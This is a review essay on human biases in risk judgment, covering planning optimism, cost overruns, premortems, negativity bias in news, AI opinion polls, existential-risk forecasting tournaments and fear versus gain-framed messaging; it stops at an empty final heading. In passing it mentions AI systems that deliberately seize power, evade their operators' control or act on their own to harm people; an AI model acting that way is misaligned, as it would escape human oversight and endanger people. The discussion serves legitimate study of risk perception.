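*People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) tested in five experiments whether thinking about what could go wrong makes planners less over-optimistic, and found that it did not. In the first, 81 students each chose an assignment due within three weeks and described how they would complete it. Some wrote a best-case scenario, some a worst-case scenario and some a realistic one. The realistic scenarios were much like the best-case ones, with about one future problem for every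 two scenarios, compared with nearly six in each worst-case scenario. The students then predicted when they would actually finish, and the type of scenario they had written made no significant difference. On average, they expected to finish 1.35 days early but finished almost exactly at the deadline. None expected to be late, but 20% were.

Writing more scenarios, or changing their order, seemed to make little difference. In the second experiment, 109 students wrote three different scenarios in a row, and only the first, usually the most optimistic, was clearly related to their final prediction. In the third, 100 students wrote best-case and worst-case scenarios in either order, or wrote none, and their final predictions were again much the same. On average, dates based on the worst case would have been more accurate than dates based on the best case.

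Students might have ignored their worst cases because they found them far-fetched. To test this, Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 98 students in the fourth experiment to write a plausible or implausible story about filing their tax return, either very early or on the last day. In the fifth, another 98 students each read one of these stories and predicted when its writer would actually file. The average predictions, in days before the deadline, were as follows.

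| Story | Writer's prediction | Reader's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, plausible | 19.5 | 24.3 |
| Optimistic, implausible | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| Pessimistic, plausible | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Pessimistic, implausible | 15.8 | 9.3 |

Writers expected to file at about the same time whether or not their pessimistic story was plausible. Readers, however, took the pessimistic stories too seriously. Those who read one predicted that the writer would file about 6 days before the deadline, when the true average was 13 days. Those who read an optimistic story predicted a date that was too early by a similar amount. So outsiders aren't automatically more accurate, and may simply believe whatever story they are given.

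Readers also knew less about the writers than the writers knew about themselves, which could explain part of the difference. The participants were individuals working on short tasks with fixed deadlines, and Newby-Clark and colleagues note that companies such as Shell use much more elaborate scenario exercises, reportedly with success. But working in a team doesn't seem to help. In three studies in *Collaborative planning and prediction*, people predicted when they would complete group projects, which ranged from brief laboratory tasks to long real-world ones. Their predictions became more optimistic after a group discussion, because the discussion focused on the steps to success.

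### Cost overruns and the outside view

Large public works show the same pattern at much greater expense. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 projects in 104 countries, built between 1927 and 2013. The average cost overrun, after inflation, was 24% for roads, 40% for rail and 85% for dams. Rail projects also attracted 34% fewer passengers than forecast. With average errors, a railway expected to bring $150 of benefits for every $100 spent would bring $99 for every $140, a net loss. Benefit forecasts for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants were fairly accurate on average. Forecasts did not improve over the period.

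These figures don't measure optimism bias directly. Forecasters may understate costs on purpose to get a project approved. Selection also affects the figures, as Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge. Suppose two tunnels would each really cost $100 million, and honest engineers estimate one at $90 million and the other at $110 million. If the government builds the one that looks cheaper, the records will include its 11% overrun but not the overestimate for the other tunnel. But Flyvbjerg and Bester think that badly run projects tend to hide their data, which would make the true overruns larger than the recorded ones.

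*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Team members estimated that they needed 18 to 30 more months. When asked how similar teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and took eight years. The expert had known about these teams all along but had taken the inside view, predicting from the details of the project at hand, rather than the outside view, which starts from what happened to similar projects.

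Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure:

1. Planners choose a class of past projects, broad enough to give useful statistics and narrow enough to resemble the new one.
2. They collect the results and work out how often each result occurred.
3. They place the new project in that distribution and adjust its forecast accordingly.

Suppose a new railway has an estimated cost of $1 billion, and ten comparable lines overran by 0, 10, 20, 25, 35, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 90%. Planners can use these overruns to set a budget without predicting specific problems, such as strikes or flooded tunnels. The average overrun is 40%, so the expected cost is $1.4 billion. If the government wants a budget that would have been enough for eight of the ten lines, it should set aside $1.6 billion.

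The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, and *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists Denmark, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Hong Kong among the other users. The method also avoids deliberate understatement, at least if someone independent chooses the reference class.

For a new technology, the main difficulty is choosing the reference class. A forecaster could compare the soil bacterium with earlier engineered crops or with invasive species, and would get very different answers. Flyvbjerg admits that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record. The method is therefore better suited to predicting how long a safety test of an AI system will take than whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

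### Imagining failure and success

Many organisations use a simpler technique, the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Before a project begins, the leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure, the team hears them all, and the leader looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Because the exercise assumes failure, people can voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

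Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, citing a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, *Back to the Future*. The paper doesn't fully support this claim. Its experiments varied whether people explained a past or future event, and whether the event was certain or only possible. People gave longer and more concrete explanations when the event was certain, but whether it was in the past or future made little difference. The researchers studied the kind of explanations people gave, not whether those explanations would prove correct.

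Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They had 178 people assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, using different methods. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than a general critique, a list of pros and cons or a list of cons alone. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident, and nobody carried out the plan to find out whether they were. The participants were also judging a plan that other people had written. Newby-Clark's readers, who were in the same position, took pessimistic stories seriously, but the writers didn't, so a premortem may well do less for a team that is attached to its own schedule.

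Some research suggests that picturing success can backfire. In *Expectation, Fantasy, and Weight Loss*, Oettingen and Wadden (1991) followed 25 obese women through a weight-loss programme. Those who expected to succeed lost more weight, but those with the most positive daydreams about it lost less. A daydream, unlike an expectation, need not involve any judgment about what is likely. Because the study was small and had no random assignment, it can't show that the daydreams caused the women to lose less weight.

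Oettingen's alternative is mental contrasting, in which people picture the goal and then the main obstacle to it. It is supposed to increase effort when success is likely and help people give up the goal when it isn't. Researchers often combine it with "if-then" plans for handling the obstacle. In *Self-Regulation Strategies Improve Self-Discipline in Adolescents* (2011), Duckworth, Grant and colleagues randomly assigned 66 high-school students to a half-hour exercise combining the two methods or to an unrelated writing task. The first group later completed over 60% more practice questions for an important exam. A 2021 meta-analysis by Wang, Wang and Gai found that the combined method had a modest average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. These trials measured whether people reached their goals, so they provide little evidence about whether contrasting makes forecasts more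 accurate. They do suggest that thinking about a good outcome works well in combination with thinking about obstacles.

People also differ in what helps them. Julie Norem studies defensive pessimism, a strategy in which anxious people set low expectations and go over everything that might go wrong. In *Defensive Pessimism*, Norem and Cantor (1986) found that students who relied on this strategy performed worse when experimenters encouraged them, which interfered with the strategy. In *Reflection and Distraction*, Spencer and Norem (1996) had students prepare to throw darts by imagining problems and how they would correct them, imagining a flawless performance, or relaxing. The defensive pessimists threw best after imagining problems, and the more optimistic students after relaxing. These were short tasks with immediate results, and the low expectations were useful as motivation even if they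 were inaccurate. An institution would have to correct such expectations before basing a budget on them.

### Vivid scenarios without probabilities

Governments preparing for new technologies often ask experts to imagine possible disasters without asking how likely they are. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) call this possibilistic thinking and criticise it in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They see its appeal, since nobody can calculate the probability of most outcomes of a war fought with AI. But people still form impressions of the probabilities when none are given, and a frightening or detailed story tends to seem more likely than it is.

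Detail is especially misleading because each extra step makes a story less probable, yet most people find the full story more convincing than a bare statement that something will go wrong. If a disaster requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

Montgomery and Nelson worry that a few exotic scenarios crowd out likelier ones. Their AI example is the story of a machine that wipes out humanity to make paperclips. They think this is extremely implausible and distracts people from likelier dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. So their complaint is about which catastrophes planners study. They also cite a finding that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although one was very unlikely. Preparing for such an attack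 meant keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely.

The paper criticizes planning that relies on probabilities just as strongly. Officials tend to round a small probability down to zero. Before September 2001, American agencies failed to act on warnings about aircraft as weapons because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. Precise numbers can also be baseless. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, and later called the statement gibberish. Scenarios can expose weaknesses regardless of how likely they are. A 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack showed that hospitals had no spare capacity, which would matter in many other emergencies.

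Montgomery and Nelson recommend using a range of scenarios written by experts, including commonplace ones. They also want scenarios to depart as little as possible from existing technology, but an AI planner who followed that advice in 2020 would have had trouble preparing for the systems of 2026. They support their recommendations with historical examples and general psychology, and report no experiment that compares planners who used scenarios with planners who didn't.

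### Who is likely to make which mistake?

People ignore their own worst cases but can't stop thinking about a frightening story. Newby-Clark's tax experiments suggest that this difference depends on whose plan it is. Negativity bias concerns how strongly people react to something bad once it has happened or has their attention, while over-optimism about plans concerns how likely they think their own efforts are to fail. For example, a student can dread handing in a thesis late and still expect to hand it in on time.

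An official could make both errors at once. Suppose the true chance of damage from the soil bacterium is 5%, but the official helped to design the containment and believes that the chance is 2%. Suppose the official also counts losses at 1.955 times their size, the average from the research on loss aversion. The value of release then looks like

(0.98 × 100) − (0.02 × 1,000 × 1.955) = 98 − 39.1 = +58.9.

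The correct figure is +45, so the official is too keen on release despite giving losses nearly double weight.

AI developers are in much the same position as the thesis students when they predict how long their safety work will take or whether a fix will hold. They discuss these plans with colleagues who share them, and they have commercial reasons to sound confident. But over-optimism could also lead them to expect powerful systems, and the dangers that come with them, too early. The planning fallacy therefore gives more reason to doubt a promise that a particular safeguard will be ready in time than to conclude that developers underrate every risk from AI.

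Regulators mostly judge other people's technology, as Newby-Clark's readers judged other people's tax returns. If the comparison holds, regulators may overreact both to a vivid disaster scenario and to a company's rosy account of its product. When they plan their own work, such as writing rules or hiring inspectors, they are probably as optimistic as anyone else.

Most people have no AI project to be optimistic about. They might still believe that AI threatens other people's jobs more than their own, but Harris's objection would apply to a survey that found this. If only a minority of workers will lose their jobs, most people's risk really could be below average.

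Applying these findings to emerging technologies is extrapolation, since they come from students, football fans and railway builders. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, review how such biases could affect developers, policymakers and the public, but they too argue mainly by analogy. They point out that the same bias can raise or lower people's estimates of risk. Repeated headlines about doom may make AI seem more dangerous than it is, while repeated assurances from companies may make it seem safer. People may also underrate the risk of human extinction because nobody can remember one.

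More direct evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. An AI company could ask its teams to predict when each safety evaluation will finish and how many serious faults it will find. Outsiders could make the same predictions from records of past evaluations, and the company could then compare both sets with the results.

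## News, polls and forecasts: do dangers get too much attention?

People who have no AI project of their own hear about its dangers largely from the news. If readers prefer bad news and editors supply it, the public could become too frightened of AI even if no one lies. To show this has happened, critics would need evidence that bad news attracts people, that it changes what they believe, and that the resulting beliefs are more pessimistic than the facts justify. There is a fair amount of evidence on the first point, though it is mixed, and much less on the other two.

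### Bodily reactions to bad news

In *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) tested whether people around the world react more strongly to bad news than to good. They showed seven BBC stories to each of 1,156 people in 17 countries. Five were international, and two, one good and one bad, came from the participant's own country. Finger sensors tracked heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people become aroused and sweat slightly more.

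On average, skin conductance was higher and heart rate more variable during the negative stories. Soroka and colleagues think this helps explain why news is mostly negative in so many countries, since the habits of American journalists can't account for the pattern everywhere.

However, the participants differed a great deal. Warren (2019) reports in *People's responses to news clips suggest there is a greater market* that many showed no change, or a weaker reaction, as a story became more negative. Their country of residence explained little of the difference. Soroka and colleagues concluded that there may be a larger audience for good news than editors assume.

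In *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024) found that the effect on skin conductance was statistically significant in nine of the countries but not in the other eight. People in those eight countries may still have the bias, since the study averaged only 68 participants per country and a small effect can easily fail to reach significance in a sample of that size.

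Dubèl and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in the Netherlands, with four of the original clips and 97 people in the analysis. The effect on skin conductance was in the same direction but less than half as large, and it was not significant. The result is compatible with both the original effect and no effect. Sensors above the eyebrow showed that people frowned more at the bad clips. But when participants rated how aroused they felt on a nine-point scale, the good clips averaged 6.45 and the bad ones 4.76. These ratings had almost no correlation with skin conductance, so it isn't clear that sweatier fingers mean a person is more absorbed in a story.

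The clips also illustrate Corns's objection about size. The negative clips were about a fire that destroyed a small town in Peru and a food shortage in Niger. The positive ones were about zoo gorillas returning to the wild and an 11-year-old who makes animated films. A food shortage is a much bigger event than a child's films, so a stronger reaction to it needn't be a bias.

### Which headlines people click

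Upworthy, an American website known for click-bait, used to test its headlines by showing visitors different versions at random and counting the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained 22,743 of these trials from 2013 to 2015, with about 105,000 variants. They kept the 12,448 trials that compared headlines. All the headlines in a trial led to the same story, so any difference in clicks came from the presentation.

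In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These percentages are relative to a low click rate. The average headline received 139 clicks for every 10,000 times Upworthy displayed it, so one more negative word would bring in about three more clicks.

Robertson and colleagues had expected words associated with fear and anger to attract readers, but fearful words reduced clicks and angry words had no clear effect. Sad words did attract readers. This makes it harder to use the study to explain frightening stories about AI. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing, which is public, than for reading, which is private. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) covers 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites,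 and reports that social media users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to the negative ones. But that comparison was between different articles, and the negative ones may have reported more important events.

The main Upworthy result has held up in two checks. Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive of trials, reported that a technical fault had probably spoiled the random assignment in 22% of them. Robertson and colleagues reran their analysis without those trials and got nearly identical results. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, had two language models judge the tone of the headlines instead of counting words from a dictionary, as the original study had. Negative headlines still drew more clicks, but positive ones no longer drew fewer. Counting words can mislead because a word's tone depends on its context. For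 example, one of the most common "positive" words in the original study was "pretty", which isn't positive in a phrase like "pretty bad".

Some of the attraction of negative news may come from conflict between groups. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines for negativity and for language about group identity. Negative language alone increased the click rate by 4.3%, identity language alone by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%. Negativity about a group that readers didn't belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about their own group. A story about greedy technology executives would therefore probably get more clicks than one about a dangerous machine.

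These trials, run more than a decade ago, show what made visitors to one website click, but not what they felt or believed afterwards. The archive has no data on individuals, and the result may not apply to other sites. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* (2026) draws on more than 150,000 headline trials on 398 news platforms and reports no average effect of negative language. The effect varied sharply across platforms, and the platforms' content and structure didn't explain why. Experiments with 8,369 people suggested that readers' goals matter. Those who wanted credible information took negative language as a sign of manipulation, while it could appeal to people reading for enjoyment.

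In *Negativity Biases Online*, Noh and Soroka (2025) followed about 25,000 users of a news app for six months and found that some consistently favoured negative stories more than others did.

Bad news may not make people more cautious. *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion* reports an experiment in which 229 people watched either a negative or a neutral news video. The negative video clearly worsened their mood, but it didn't make them less willing to take risks or accept unknown odds. However, each person watched only one video, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of years of headlines.

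### What people tell pollsters about AI

Americans are worried about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. The wording affects the numbers, because many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one.

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew varies the order of the first two answers. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021.

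Other polls ask about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the results of a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between a news agency and a research institute. Pew asked a similar question for *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,330 adults how AI would affect the United States over the next ten years.

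| Poll | Subject | Worried answer | Middle answer | Favourable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | AI in daily life | More concerned, 52% | Equally both, 37% | More excited, 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Effect on the country | Negative, 42% | Equal, 32% | Positive, 17% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Speed of development | Too fast, 64% | About right, 27% | Too slow, 8% |
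| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Speed of progress | Too quickly, 63% | About right, 19% | Too slowly, 2% |

When Pew asked about the pace of AI, 16% said they weren't sure. Fewer people called the pace right or too slow than in the AP-NORC poll, but almost the same share called it too fast. The "too fast" answer seems fairly robust, though it isn't clear what people are comparing the speed with. They might mean that AI is moving too fast for safety, for their own jobs or for the government. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

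Many people are optimistic about some uses of AI. The Annenberg researchers also asked what impact people expected AI to have in specific areas. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that 57% expected a positive effect on medical research, compared with 19% for the economy and 5% for relations with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes similarly mixed views in a September poll of 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and very few wanted to stop it altogether.

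Many people expect medical benefits and still give a poor overall verdict. This may be negativity dominance, in which the bad parts of a mixture count for too much, or they may think that jobs and the economy matter more than medical research. The polls don't show which explanation is right.

Only one of these surveys comes close to asking whether AI gets too much attention. In Pew Research Center's *Views of AI's impact on society and human abilities* (2025), 36% of Americans said people had made AI out to be a smaller deal than it really is, 21% said a bigger deal, and another 36% said the treatment was about right. The question didn't separate AI's dangers from its benefits, so someone who answered "smaller" could have had either in mind.

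Ipsos's 32-country survey *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. In a related finding, Gallup reported that people in wealthy countries where many use AI every day tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

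Among individuals, though, familiarity with AI seems to reduce concern. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites German studies in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and more benefits. Both patterns can hold if wealthy countries have other reasons to worry, such as more office jobs to lose. An evolved negativity bias that all humans share can't explain these regional differences by itself.

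### Why worry isn't proof of bias

People can feel more concerned than excited about a technology without believing anything false about it. An official who approved the release of the soil bacterium could still tell a pollster that the possible damage was the greater concern. To show a bias, the pollster would have to ask how likely the official thought the damage was, then check whether that estimate was accurate.

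Poll percentages also count people without measuring how strongly they feel. In Pew's survey, nearly six Americans were more concerned than excited for each one who was more excited. If everyone in a country leaned very slightly towards concern, the result would be 100% to 0%, even though nobody was very worried. So these totals can't show that Americans give dangers six times as much weight as benefits.

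Values also affect the answers. In a survey of 1,330 American adults in May 2024, Palm and colleagues found that concern about AI was associated with people's experience of chatbots, their trust in science and their support for precaution over unrestricted innovation. Two people who agree on every probability could still answer differently if only one thinks companies should prove a product safe before selling it.

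Researchers will eventually be able to check some of the public's beliefs. In Pew's June survey, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and 5% expected more. If employment has grown by 2046 despite AI, the majority will have been wrong, though economists will still have to work out what would have happened without AI. Until then, the best available check is to compare the public's beliefs with those of people who know more about AI or have a good record of forecasting.

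### What AI researchers expect

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. Across all respondents, the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

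So a typical AI researcher was hopeful on balance and also took the chance of catastrophe seriously. That doesn't fit the idea that people worry about AI because they can't see its benefits.

The exact percentages deserve less trust. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but the change of wording put them 69 years apart. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey in 2022. AI researchers have no special training in forecasting, and their estimates of the chance of extinction are unlikely to be more consistent than their dates.

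### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and described it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The 169 participants were 80 experts, many of them specialists in a particular danger such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams over several months, and could win money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. The table below gives the median estimates for the period up to 2100. In its last column, the estimates for AI come from AI specialists.

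| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The specialists thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and the gap barely narrowed after months of argument. There are reasons to doubt both groups. People who already fear AI may be more likely to make a career of studying its risks, so the specialists could have been unusually worried from the start. The superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next year or so, for which estimating from similar past events often works well, but human extinction has no similar past events to estimate from.

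If specialists tended to exaggerate in general, their short-term forecasts might show it too. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the questions that had come due by 2025. Overall, experts and superforecasters did not differ significantly in accuracy on these questions.

Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Across that question and three others about tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

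These errors count against the suspicion that people who worry about AI exaggerate what it will be able to do, but they don't show that the specialists were right about the danger. Faster progress brings medical discoveries sooner as well as hazards, though it also leaves less time to make the systems safe. Forecasters also overestimated progress in some climate technologies, such as making hydrogen with clean energy. The institute found no clear relationship between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk, so readers can't use the accuracy scores to decide which estimate to believe.

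### Forecasts that nobody can score

Waiting wouldn't help much either. Suppose the year 2100 arrives and AI hasn't wiped out humanity. The superforecasters' median estimate gave that outcome a probability of 99.62%, and the AI specialists' gave it 97%. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two:

0.9962 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.027.

Survival would therefore shift the odds towards the superforecasters by less than 3%. Shifting them by a factor of ten would take about 86 separate dangers on which the groups disagreed by the same amount, with humanity surviving all of them (1.027⁸⁶ ≈ 10). If AI did destroy humanity, that would favour the specialists by a factor of about eight, but nobody would be alive to use the evidence.

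Forecasters can build a track record on smaller events that might come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system evading its operators' control or helping someone make a weapon. Such a record would be useful, but applying it to extinction requires a theory of how small failures turn into large ones, which is much of what the two groups disagree about. Histories of earlier technology scares can show how often people have raised false alarms, but they can't provide a frequency for an event that has never happened.

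So forecasting records can't show that the dangers of AI get too much attention, and accepting the lower estimate wouldn't settle the question either. In a world of eight billion people, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance means 240 million. A government that accepted the superforecasters' 0.38% could still conclude that the danger deserved far more money than it was getting, if there were projects that would reduce it.

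## Trials of fearful and hopeful messages

Campaigners disagree about whether frightening voters and officials helps persuade them to support spending more on a danger. The psychologist and economist Per Espen Stoknes argues against using fear in *What We Think About When We Try Not to Think About Global Warming*, a 2015 book on climate change. Stoknes argues that people recoil from messages of doom and that apocalyptic stories about the climate have helped to produce a stalemate, but that hopeful stories could undo some of the damage.

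Some people who write about AI safety now also argue for keeping the warnings but adding more hopeful stories. They point out that films and books about AI are mostly gloomy, and they worry that a public that hears only about catastrophe will either ignore the subject or demand rules so strict that they block useful systems. They think descriptions of cured diseases and better schools would give people something to work for and might draw talented researchers into the field. Loss aversion seems to favour warnings, but they reply that people's responses to small gambles are a poor guide to how they respond to the possible end of civilisation.

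The argument rests on two claims, that fearful messages fail and that hopeful ones work better. Each claim needs its own evidence, because fearful messages could work, but less well than hopeful ones.

### Does fear backfire?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results from 248 groups of participants, 27,372 people in all. Most of the studies were about health topics such as smoking and vaccination. Some people saw a frightening message, and the others saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the frightening messages moved people in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who saw the frightening message would score above the average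 of the others, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

That effect is modest, but it doesn't suggest that fear paralyzed people. Very frightening messages did not do clearly worse than moderately frightening ones. In the 21 comparisons that allowed a fair test, the difference was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.24. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening probably adds little, though the interval is too wide to rule out some harm.

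Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired, but the results varied widely, and some individual messages did backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a trial by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

### Something effective to do

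Several theories could explain why some fear appeals work better than others. In these theories, a frightened person judges the threat and then whether the recommended action would remove it. If the action would work, the person can reduce the fear by taking it; otherwise, they can still feel better by avoiding the subject or denying the danger. A leaflet on tetanus should therefore describe the disease and state that a vaccine prevents it.

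Fear appeals worked even when they didn't assure people that the advice would work or that they could follow it, but they were about twice as effective when they did. The average effect was 0.43 with that assurance and 0.21 without it.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked at the two kinds of assurance separately, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had more influence on intentions and behaviour when they included evidence that the recommended action works. Telling people they could take the action made no difference. The studies that included evidence that the action works may have differed in other ways too, but the result fits the theory.

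Campaigners against AI catastrophe have a harder task than vaccination clinics. They can ask readers to sign a petition or write to a politician, but they can't honestly promise that this will prevent the catastrophe. Political campaigns also need people to act repeatedly, and fear appeals had a smaller average effect when they recommended repeated action (0.21) than when they recommended a single action (0.43).

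It also matters whether readers think the harm could happen to them. Messages that stressed only how bad the harm would be improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Those that also stressed the reader's own risk improved all three. A warning about extinction describes the worst possible harm, but many readers may feel it has little to do with them.

### What people do, and for how long

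Much of the research on fear appeals measures what people think or intend shortly after reading a message. In the studies Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, researchers measured the outcome on the same day in 194 samples and more than two weeks later in only 27. The average effect was no smaller in the later group, which is some evidence that the effect doesn't fade quickly. But the two groups come from different studies, so we can't tell from this comparison how the effect changed over time in the same people.

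Evidence about behaviour is even thinner in some areas. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, reports generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, by Sato and Takasaki, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine. Bigsby and Albarracín also cite an earlier meta-analysis by Peters and colleagues, in which the average effect of fear appeals on behaviour was 0.11 and not statistically significant. That meta-analysis used only eight comparisons, so it could easily have missed a small real effect.

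All these studies compare fearful messages with less fearful ones or with no message. They are evidence against the claim that fear generally paralyses people, but they can't show whether hopeful messages would have worked better.

### Gains and losses

Advocates of hopeful messages often cite a meta-analysis by Gallagher and Updegraff (2012), *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, which compares two ways of giving the same advice. A gain-framed message describes the benefits of following the advice, such as healthy skin for people who use sunscreen. A loss-framed message describes the harms of ignoring it, such as a higher risk of skin cancer.

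Gallagher and Updegraff collected 189 results from 94 published studies. Messages about the benefits of acting (gain-framed) were better than messages about the harms of not acting (loss-framed) at getting people to take preventive measures, particularly protecting their skin, giving up smoking and exercising. The correlation was 0.083, which is roughly what would result if 54% of people followed the advice after a gain-framed message and 46% after a loss-framed one. Framing had no detectable effect on attitudes or intentions, or on how well messages persuaded people to get checked for a disease.

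The frame affected behaviour but not intentions, which is odd because intentions are usually easier to change. Gain frames might help people carry out what they already mean to do, or the studies that measured behaviour might have differed from the others. Part of the advantage may also fade over time. The correlation was 0.150 when researchers measured preventive behaviour immediately and 0.077 when they followed up later, though this difference was significant in only one of two analyses.

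Other reviews suggest that the advantage of gain frames is narrow:

- **Vaccination.** *The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination* (2012) covers 32 comparisons with 11,814 people and reports no significant difference.
- **Screening.** O'Keefe and Jensen (2009), in *The relative persuasiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed messages for encouraging disease detection*, found a tiny advantage for loss frames, a correlation of 0.04. Among the separate kinds of screening, it was significant only for breast cancer.
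- **Exercise.** *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes*, a newer meta-analysis of studies with inactive adults, puts the advantage of gain frames at 0.10 standard deviations for intentions and 0.15 for behaviour, neither of them significant. Gallagher and Updegraff's correlation comes to about 0.17 on the same scale, so the newer figure for behaviour doesn't contradict theirs.

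*Choice architecture interventions to change physical activity and sedentary behavior* lists nine studies that measured exercise after the messages had stopped. Gain frames did better in three of them. None of the five studies that measured intentions at that stage found a difference.

Gain-framing studies are weak support for the idea that hopeful stories about AI would move people to act. A leaflet about sunscreen offers readers a personal benefit for something they can do the same afternoon, whereas if AI cures Alzheimer's disease, people will benefit whether or not they helped to make AI safe.

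### One message, four outcomes

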